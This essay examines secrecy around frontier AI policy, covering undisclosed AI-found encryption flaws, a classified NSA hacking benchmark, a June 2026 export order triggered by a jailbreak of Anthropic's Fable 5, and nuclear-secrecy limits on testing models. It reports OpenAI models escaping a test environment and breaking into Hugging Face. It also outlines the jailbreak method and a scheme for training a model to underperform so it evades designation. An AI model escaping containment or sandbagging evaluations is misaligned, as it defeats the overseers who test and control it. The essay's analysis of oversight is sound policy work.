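The companies say their findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public". To test that, a cryptographer would need to know which code is affected and how much the findings reduce the work of breaking it, but their joint statement includes neither detail. A method that makes an attack a million times faster is harmless if the attack would otherwise take a hundred billion years, because it would still take a hundred thousand. The same method would shorten a ten-thousand-year attack to less than four days.

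Outsiders can guess where the flaw is from the recommended fix, post-quantum cryptography. It replaces RSA and systems based on elliptic curves, so the flaw is probably somewhere among these. But somebody deciding which system to replace first would want to know which one has the flaw. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that bitcoin relies on elliptic curves to prove that an owner has authorised a payment, and that the companies did not say whether that mathematics was affected.

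The official notices did not help much. On December 2 three federal bodies, including the NSA, said that there was no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, though they could both be true if the danger is serious but some years away, or if it falls mainly on secrets that must be kept for decades. Three days later the companies and the government issued reassurances, which *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes as coordinated.

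Two companies found weaknesses separately, which is decent evidence that the weaknesses exist. It is much poorer evidence of how urgent they are, because both companies consulted the same officials about what to say and both have customers to reassure. Even Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, cited the authorities' assessment of the urgency and offered no calculation of her own.

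A company could easily prove that it can break a code by solving a public challenge, such as factoring a large number that nobody else has managed to factor, without revealing its method. Proving that an attack is still too slow to matter is harder, because the company would have to show the method to experts, who would look for ways to speed it up.

The government has shown secret work to outside experts before. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while letting officials with legal authority decode them. The chip's cipher, Skipjack, was secret, so the government let five outside experts examine it. They reported no significant risk that anyone would find a shortcut to breaking it. After the government declassified Skipjack in 1998, academics quickly found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 steps, but not on the full cipher, so the panel's judgement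 held up.

But the panel had looked mainly at the cipher, and the chip had a flaw elsewhere. Each message carried a field that let officials recover its key, protected by a checksum of only 16 bits. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, tested a device built on the same design and realised in 1994 that a user could try random values for the field until one passed the checksum, which had only 65,536 possible values. The device would then encrypt the message as usual, but the officials' copy of the key would be useless. Castro credits this discovery with showing that the government's safeguards could create weaknesses, and the administration eventually abandoned the chip.

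Blaze had no access to the secret cipher, but he didn't need it because he had a device he could experiment on. Nobody outside the companies and the government has anything comparable for testing the 2026 findings. A panel with access to the attacks could at least check the claim about urgency and publish its conclusion without revealing the methods. The panel would carry more weight if the NSA did not choose its members. The joint statement does not mention such a panel.

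## The classified test for frontier AI models under Executive Order 14409

Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, the director of the NSA decides which AI models are so capable at hacking that the government should see them before other organisations do. The order classifies the test for making that decision. It does not require secrecy for the rest of the programme, but the government has kept nearly all of that from the public too.

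### What the order says

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to build "a classified benchmarking process". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, in this case on their ability to hack. The agencies also had to choose a threshold, and a model that passes it becomes a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not otherwise define the term.

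The order then leaves "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. The previous sentence mentions choosing a threshold, designating models and sharing the results, so it isn't clear which determination is meant. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the director both sets the standard and applies it. In a letter to the White House, Republican senator Budd (2026) took it to mean that the director also decides when to share results. On any of these readings, the director decides. He has to consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House, but the order does not let them overrule him.

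The agencies may share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The order gives outside researchers no other way to see a result, and this one may not help a critic much. To read a classified assessment, she would need a clearance and a need to know, and she could not publish what she learned. Theodore Postol refused to read a secret document about missile defence in 2000 for this reason. Breaking Defense (2026) noted that even the company that built a model may not learn its test results.

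The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a company can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" to get the model early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order counts the 30 days back from release to the other trusted partners, though news reports often count them back from public release. A company that planned to give a model to electricity suppliers on October 1 could give it to the government on September 1, and the public might not get it until November.

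Section 3 does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A company can therefore refuse to hand over a model, though it has no way to decline the label. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". His complaint applies mainly to models already on sale, because the NSA cannot test an unreleased model that nobody has given it. The bar on licensing also leaves officials free to use other laws, and ten days later they used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline.

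The order classifies the test, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is classified too. The order does not classify the framework or the names of covered models and trusted partners. Officials could still classify some of these details under the ordinary rules, but they would have to identify the damage that disclosure could cause.

Even before the order, outsiders had no right to see the government's test results. Earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service. But the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had chosen to publish some of its work, including an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. Budd wrote because of reports that officials had told the center to stop publishing. He supported the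 NSA's involvement but asked that the center keep publishing its research "to the extent possible".

### The unpublished framework

On August 3 a White House official told Axios that the framework had been ready by the August 1 deadline. The official would not say what was in it. The official said that some things might be unclassified, but that did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone".

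*'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials went through the framework the next day with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Public knowledge of its contents comes mostly from people who attended such meetings or heard about them. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) cites them as saying that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. This sounds broader than the order, which mentions only hacking ability. During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several offices would take part in the review, and they wanted companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

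The framework excludes open-weight models and says that nothing in it restricts them once they are public. That may change, since *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials were considering adding them. On the day companies heard about the exclusion, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that he wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

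Excluding open-weight models is odd on safety grounds, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model. It also means the secret test covers the models that outsiders are least able to test themselves. If the NSA misjudged an open-weight model, a university laboratory could download it and show the mistake.

Mitchell reports two defences of the secrecy: national security, and the fact that the framework was still changing. The second is weak, since agencies can publish a dated version and replace it later. Neil Chilson, also of the Abundance Institute, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". That distinction seems right, though some details of the programme, such as where the government stores the models, plainly need protection.

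On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations asked the President to publish the framework. The groups ranged from Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government, to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They accepted that officials might need to withhold some portions, but wanted to see the standards, requirements and structure. They also argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers.

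Secrecy could also make the programme less effective by reducing the number of models the government sees. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* describes a worry that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer for a review they knew little about.

### Thirty records, none released

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued four federal agencies on September 1. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) says the group sought the framework's text, the terms and participants, how officials choose who gets access, and the programme's legal basis, but not the benchmark or the threshold.

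The complaint also describes a harm to independent evaluators. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By the end of August, OpenAI had published a technical report on the incident, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own analysis. Protect Democracy argued that people trying to prevent a repeat could not tell whether the government's review tested for this kind of failure, or whether their fixes would conflict with federal requirements they had never seen. The problem is specific and believable, but the complaint gives no example of an evaluator who changed or dropped any work because of it.

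In September Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On October 30 the National Cyber Director's office replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Protect Democracy posted the reply on its website along with the government's index, which describes each record and gives the legal grounds for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) goes through the index.

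One of the records is the framework itself, a seven-page Word document dated July 31. The government withheld it partly under the exemption for classified information, saying that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security. That is hard to reconcile with what the White House official said in August. The official may have been imprecise, or somebody may have classified the document later, which the rules allow even after someone has requested it. If it was already classified on August 4, everyone who saw it at the company briefing should have had a security clearance.

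Perhaps only a few lines are secret, such as a description of the threshold. In that case the government should normally black out those lines and release the rest, but it said it could not reasonably separate anything. It is hard to believe that all seven pages, including whatever they say about how a company signs up, would help a hacker or a foreign government.

The government also relied on an exemption that protects internal deliberations, legal advice and presidential communications. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had filed his own request, and told Mitchell that final decisions like this one are "textbook public records". His argument is good against the claim about deliberations, because officials had finished the framework, but weaker against the claim about presidential communications, because that protection can cover final documents too.

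The government also withheld a May 24 draft of the executive order, which it identified as the record that covers the programme's legal basis. The draft includes a discussion of legal authority with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.

The other 28 records are emails and one letter, 46 pages in total, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists. This is a better reason for secrecy than the ones it gave for the framework, since a company may not want competitors to know its customers, and a list of banks with early access would interest criminals. But it does not justify hiding how officials choose which customers get early access.

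Even without the records, the index shows that the emails began on June 25, so the government was already approving trusted partners about five weeks before it finished the framework. The emails continued until September 17, which suggests that the programme was running by then. Outsiders could not have established this from the official statements. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions.

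### Reports of rejected models

In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that he did not disclose whether any company had given the agency an unreleased model.

VandeHei went much further in the December 6 article that described the encryption dispute. He wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". He did not name the models, explain what was wrong with them or say who had told him.

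VandeHei's account may refer partly to cases that were already public. The government had taken the two Anthropic models offline in June, and Forlini reports that it worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 in July. If VandeHei also meant other models, the government has kept them off the market without any public record, under an order that does not authorise licensing.

Officials would not need a formal power to delay a product, because a company that had watched Anthropic lose two products within hours might well agree to a delay if an official asked. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had warned in August of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", Semafor reported. VandeHei's account is consistent with that warning but has too little detail to confirm it.

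On December 8, the NSA said it was not slowing AI, Barrett reported. It was responding to reports about code-breaking research, so the statement does not settle the matter.

VandeHei also connects the NSA's hidden work to the President's choice of Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Task Force". The connection is plausible because Clayton oversees the NSA, but it is VandeHei's inference.

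A secret rejection is even harder to criticise than a secret test score, because outsiders do not know there is a decision to question. If the NSA announced that a model had failed, they could at least ask how the agency had reached that result. The company could disclose the rejection itself, but it will need the same officials' goodwill when it submits its next model.

### What secrecy protects

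The order does not explain why the benchmark has to be classified, but there are good reasons to hide much of it. One is that developers could cheat if they saw the tasks. If the benchmark had 100 tasks and a threshold of 60, a developer whose model solved 63 could train it to fail four of them. The model would then score 59 and escape designation while remaining almost as good at hacking.

Criminals could also use a published benchmark's scores to choose a model for each kind of attack. If testers had copied the layout of a real military network to make a task realistic, publishing the task would reveal the layout.

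Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and accountability gaps in Trump's new AI executive order* contrasts the programme with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits. Regulators in those fields use some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually review. The comparison is useful, although published tests are sometimes gamed. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise the official American emissions test and pollute less during it. University researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, which they could do because they had the cars and knew the official limits. A critic of the NSA's test has neither the unreleased model nor the threshold.

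Still, officials could release a good deal without helping anyone cheat. On a benchmark of 40 tasks with a threshold of 24, a model that can solve half of all such tasks would be expected to solve 20, but it would reach 24 or more by luck about 13 percent of the time, assuming that success on one task does not affect success on another. With 400 tasks and a threshold of 240, the same model would pass less than once in 10,000 tries. So if the NSA published only the number of tasks, any statistician could tell whether the test was big enough to separate models reliably, and the number would be almost useless to a hacker. The agency could also publish retired tasks, provided that developers had fixed the weaknesses in them.

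### Outside assessors

The NSA has an interest in the results of its own test, because a low threshold would bring it more models. When it designates a model as covered, the framework asks the developer to give the government early access, and the agency wants to use such models as well as test them. Defense One cites New York Times reporting that the NSA was trying out versions of Anthropic's Mythos, partly to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Nothing public suggests that the agency chose its threshold to get more models, but outsiders can't check.

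Taking the job away from the NSA would also have a drawback, because few civilian offices know as much about breaking into computers. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models, though that may be an exaggeration.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes an outside assessment before government officials make the final decision. The Defense Department would designate federally funded research and development centers as the assessors. These organisations do long-term technical work for the government under special agreements. The Federation suggests four, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. It compares the arrangement to FedRAMP, the government's system for approving cloud computing services.

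The proposal is practical because the centers already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the Defense Department. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the AI companies whose models they would assess. The Federation admits that an extra step would take time and resources, which could be a problem when the government may have a model for only 30 days. The assessors could avoid most of the delay by checking the benchmark once, before anyone uses it, and then reviewing a sample of the results.

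Such a check would probably catch honest mistakes, such as a time limit that is too short or a scoring program that misses successful attacks. But the centers are much more independent of the companies than of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already pays for much of their work. The NSA also sponsors one of the four centers, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses.

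The Atomic Energy Commission also paid for capable experts, but it left Brookhaven's alarming study of reactor accidents in draft. Experts who assess the NSA's benchmark could likewise see their conclusions go unpublished unless they had a right to publish them.

The assessors could publish their conclusions without revealing secrets. They might report that the benchmark had enough tasks, that its time limits were too short, and that they disagreed with two of the NSA's eleven designations. The experts who examined the secret Skipjack cipher in 1993 published a conclusion of this sort. A critic would still have to trust the assessors, but she could quote their specific findings when an official told a Senate committee that the test was sound.

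The Federation also wants NIST, the federal standards institute, to publish criteria for trusted partners. This would be easier because the criteria need not mention the benchmark. A hospital or a university security laboratory could then see whether it might qualify. But the order describes trusted partners as a way to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, so a researcher who wanted early access to check the NSA's judgement might not qualify.

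A sponsor outside the Defense Department would give assessors more distance from the NSA. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* separately proposes a new federally funded center, serving the Commerce Department, to measure and evaluate AI models. Its staff would be freer to contradict the NSA, but they could still lose the ability to publish. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is also part of the Commerce Department, and it was reportedly ordered to stop publishing its findings.

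## The export order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

Outsiders can test a closed AI model only by sending it tasks and scoring its answers, so whoever decides who may use the model also decides who may test it. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two of its models from every foreign national, and within hours the company had switched both off for everyone.

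### From the first letter to the last

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

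Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. In the letter, quoted by News Times (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". That included foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firms Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and HSF Kramer, in an article, report that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality that quickly, so Americans lost access too.

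On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. It let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that "operate and defend critical infrastructure", so a university laboratory was unlikely to qualify. The letter did not change the controls on Fable 5. Taken literally, the rules now let a Canadian engineer at Anthropic use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, which had more safeguards.

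Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, after eighteen days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### The disputed jailbreak

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details. The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards.

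The two sides described this jailbreak differently. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said it made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said a tester had found a handful of minor flaws. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), presents both accounts. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. But a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

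The best argument for the order is that waiting was too risky. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Since Fable 5 is the same model behind a filter, a jailbreak that removed the whole filter would have given that ability to anyone with a subscription. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless presents the order on this reading as the conservative choice, because officials could stop the exports first and settle the technical argument later. This argument, like Judge Warren's for stopping the hydrogen bomb article in 1979, depends on how likely the harm was.

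Anthropic's evidence on that point is fairly strong, if its tests were sound. It said the jailbreak was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail the company left out of its first statement but mentioned on June 30. Anthropic then gave the same task to at least eight other models, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same demonstration. An attacker could therefore have got anything this jailbreak offered elsewhere. Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but raised more false alarms during ordinary programming.

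The government gave outsiders much less to examine. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", S&P Global (2026) reports. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says researchers from that center tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, because strong safeguards can still have a flaw, but nobody can tell without reading the evaluation. Four members of Congress (2026), two from each party, had asked Lutnick on June 18 for the technical evaluations behind the order, the names of any outside evaluators, and whether the department had held other models to the same standard.

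Independent experts did speak out. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter supporting Anthropic within two days. The R Street Institute reported that a security researcher who had reviewed the findings said Amazon's team was "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". But most outsiders had to rely on the two sides' descriptions. They could try similar requests on rival models, but they couldn't repeat the test on Fable 5 because the order had led Anthropic to switch it off. A commentary from ISACA, an association for technology auditors and security staff, concluded that it was "almost impossible to know from the outside" who was right.

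Some people suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government did not plan similar controls on models with comparable abilities. But OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 two weeks later, reportedly at the government's request, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). That suggests officials were worried about more than one company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* sensibly suggests that Commerce could end the speculation by publicly explaining the threat.

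### Whether a prompt is an export

American export rules cover physical goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a company immediately, without public rule-making, by sending it an "is informed" letter. Just Security notes that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letters usually concern particular buyers, but Anthropic's concerned everyone in the world who was not American or a lawful permanent resident.

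Lutnick cited two legal powers. One lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The other covers military-intelligence uses in certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the law firm calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person on that basis, whatever their country or purpose.

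The order applied to people inside the United States through the deemed export rule. If an engineer in Boston shows a French colleague at the next desk how to make a controlled part, the law treats this as an export to France. The rule applies when somebody "releases" technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a person who sends Fable 5 a prompt receives neither, because she gets an answer while the weights stay on Anthropic's computers.

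Commerce had taken much the same view for years. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it advised that using software remotely was not an export if nobody transferred the technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, it explained that potential access to technology did not count as a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote use. The vote suggests many legislators thought the department lacked that power, though Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove doubt.

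The department's best reply would be that people can copy a model's abilities without taking its weights. In a process called distillation, they send the model an enormous number of questions and train their own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary programs. With effort, an engineer can reconstruct something like a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule excludes that version. This is a good argument about what the existing rules cover, but distillation may still be a reason to change them.

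Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government and called its legal authority "plausible". He separated three things the government might be trying to control. Model weights fit the law best, but ordinary users never receive them, so controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, perhaps including researchers needed to fix the jailbreak. The law might also cover particular answers, such as working attack code, as "technology". He thought it far from clear that the law covered all use of the model. He wanted Congress to decide whether AI should need licences at all and, if so, to write real standards and a process.

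Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, saying the shutdown had done "existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). A court might have settled some of the legal questions, but the government lifted the controls a week later. It did not give up the legal theory, and Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed out of the voluntary review of new models.

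### The rule on model weights

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration had tried a narrower approach, adding the weights of the largest closed models, but not open-weight models, to the list of controlled technology. The rule applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and had exceptions for employees, according to the AI newsletter *The Memo* (lifearchitect, 2026).

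Under that rule, a company would have needed permission to send a controlled model's weights to a laboratory in, say, Brazil. A researcher there could still have tested the model over the internet. The rule would have hindered only outsiders who needed the weights, for example to examine a model's internal workings.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule because it "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown describes the change as a policy of not enforcing the rule. In June 2026 the administration imposed a control on two models that was broader than the rule, because it covered use as well as weights and made no exception for employees.

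### A research group with foreign members

Suppose a university group wants to test Fable 5's safeguards. The professor is American, and her two students are from Canada and India. If the government controls only the model's weights, nothing changes, because the group never receives them. If it controls dangerous answers, the students can send prompts, but they may not be allowed to see the attack code the model writes when its safeguards fail, which is the result they were looking for. If the government controls all use, as it did in June, the students can't send any prompts without a licence.

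The letter told Anthropic to apply for the licences. A foreign critic of Anthropic would therefore have needed the company to ask the government for permission on her behalf.

The professor could do the testing herself, but she would have to be careful with the group's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a foreign employee might also receive a deemed export by using a model indirectly, through a tool that sends it requests. A foreign student who started the group's automatic test program could break the rule without typing a prompt.

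Most university research involves no deemed exports because the information is uncontrolled or excluded, according to Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports*. The usual protection for fundamental research would not help these students much, since it covers researchers' findings but not the controlled technology needed to produce them. Two of the intended authors could not have done the experiments for the group's paper, even though anyone could read it.

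Universities have reason to be cautious. J. Reece Roth, a professor, was convicted in 2008 and sentenced to four years in prison after giving foreign students access to Air Force research. Military research is very different from a commercial chatbot, but a university lawyer who remembers the case may well tell researchers to wait for clearer rules.

### The effect on outside testing

No outside evaluator appears to have reported publicly that the June order interrupted a test of either model or forced a group to exclude a researcher because of her nationality. There was little time for either to happen, since Fable 5 had been public for only three days. Once Anthropic turned it off, American and foreign researchers alike lost access.

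The order did interrupt other research. Naomi Unkelos-Shpigel, a software engineering researcher at Braude College in Israel, told Ynetnews in *US move to restrict Anthropic models turns AI race into geopolitical test* that she had used Fable 5 for about a day and a half and that it had "pushed my research forward". She was using the model to help with her work, not testing it, so her case doesn't show that the shutdown silenced a critic.

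Anthropic's own policies caused evaluators more trouble, at least in the public record. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes the problems they had before the shutdown. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic kept all prompts for 30 days and the foundation wanted its questions to stay secret. On the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks, and a weaker model answered in its place. Vals AI found that Fable 5 scored 93 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions with the weaker model's help, and 56 percent if refusals counted as failures. These testers had no access to Mythos 5.

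The effect on foreign governments' evaluators is harder to judge. Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, and that the EU lost it days later because of the order. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The order lasted eighteen days, so it can directly explain only a small part of that delay. Chatham House argues that limiting access for foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence that countries would need in a shared crisis.

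Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and it could still test Mythos 5 after the government restricted that model to selected American organisations, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. But Anthropic did not give the institute the next version, Mythos 5.1, before releasing it in September, though it did give it to similar American bodies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times. Nothing public connects this decision to the June order. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic had paused some outside hacking tests after one at the institute produced harmful code aimed at a real software project.

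A future order might single out foreign researchers. HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the directive. In June the company had to cut off its American customers along with everyone else, which gave many influential people a reason to object. If it can sort users by nationality next time, American companies could keep working while the Canadian and Indian students lost access.

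## Proposals to make frontier AI research secret by law

The Atomic Energy Act may already make some AI output secret. If a chatbot gave a user a correct design for a nuclear weapon, the design could be Restricted Data as soon as it appeared, even if the company had trained the model only on public documents. *AI “Born Secret”?*, by Zhang and Henderson, bases this reading on the Act and on the 1979 injunction against The Progressive, whose writer had also used public sources.

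They think the Act could also cover a model's weights. If anyone can download a model and extract weapons information from it, then the weights, or at least the ones that hold the information, might have been secret since the model learned it in training. A company that keeps its weights private and filters the model's answers would face less legal risk, because only the answers might be secret.

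Zhang and Henderson see a "high chance" of liability for such an answer. That seems too confident, because the 1979 order doesn't bind other courts, and the energy secretary or deputy secretary would have to determine that the answer was Restricted Data.

They also point out that by warning the public about its models' nuclear risks, a company helps prosecutors show that it had "reason to believe" an answer would do harm. The Act requires prosecutors to show this if the company did not intend harm. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that it was "substantially closer" to the risks it had warned of a year earlier, which included nuclear ones. Cautious lawyers might advise other companies to publish fewer warnings, which would leave outside critics with less information.

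### Testing a model when the right answers are secret

Suppose a physicist without a clearance asks a model hard questions about nuclear weapon design. She can't score the answers because the correct ones are secret. If she publishes them for others to judge and some are correct, she may have disclosed Restricted Data. A government expert who told her which ones were correct would also be disclosing secrets.

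Companies have the same problem. In February 2025 OpenAI tested its deep research model, which searches the internet and writes reports, on 222 multiple-choice questions about nuclear engineering and on a second set meant for experts. OpenAI concluded that the model could not meaningfully help anyone build a nuclear weapon. But OpenAI had used no classified information, so it could not fully assess certain steps in weapons development. It said a comprehensive evaluation would need the Energy Department's help.

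Anthropic already had that help from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. In April 2024 the NNSA began trying to get dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). After a year of testing, the agency gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be about building a weapon, written so that the company's staff were allowed to see it. The staff turned the list into a classifier that separates worrying conversations from harmless ones.

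The classifier was hard to check because the NNSA could not share everything it knew and Anthropic did not want to hand over its customers' conversations. So the company created more than 300 test prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and the agency confirmed which ones the classifier had labelled correctly. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had caught 94.8 percent of the dangerous prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly.

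An outsider can work out from those figures that about 73 percent of the prompts were dangerous, because the classifier's misses were 3.8 percent of all the prompts and 5.2 percent of the dangerous ones (3.8 ÷ 5.2). If there were 300 prompts in all, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that gets all 80 right might still wrongly flag three or four in every hundred harmless prompts. When Anthropic began using the classifier on real conversations, it did wrongly flag some in which people were discussing news from the Middle East. Anthropic disclosed this itself, and said that a second step, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, had identified them as harmless.

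Outsiders will find it hard to investigate further because Anthropic's announcement gives the classifier's scores but not what the NNSA's experts got out of Claude during their year of testing. It also omits the list of warning signs and the test prompts.

Heidy Khlaaf, a nuclear safety specialist and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which often criticises AI companies, considers Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a bomb "security theater". The institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI* summarises her argument that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, there is nothing for the classifier to protect. That may not follow, because the Philadelphia physicists in 1945 and Howard Morland in 1979 worked out important parts of the secrets without ever having seen them. The NNSA's testers may know whether Claude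 can do the same, but neither Khlaaf nor anyone who disagrees with her can look up what they found.

Some nuclear risks may be easier to study in public. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, reports that without realistic information about threats, companies struggle to design good tests or to decide which results should worry them. The experts it consulted suggested focusing on whether AI could help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a nuclear plant, partly because getting the material is the main obstacle to building a bomb. The group hopes to design tests for this that don't rely on classified information and that university researchers could repeat. This will be hard because much of what is known about security at nuclear plants is also secret, and the tests would leave questions about bomb design to the government.

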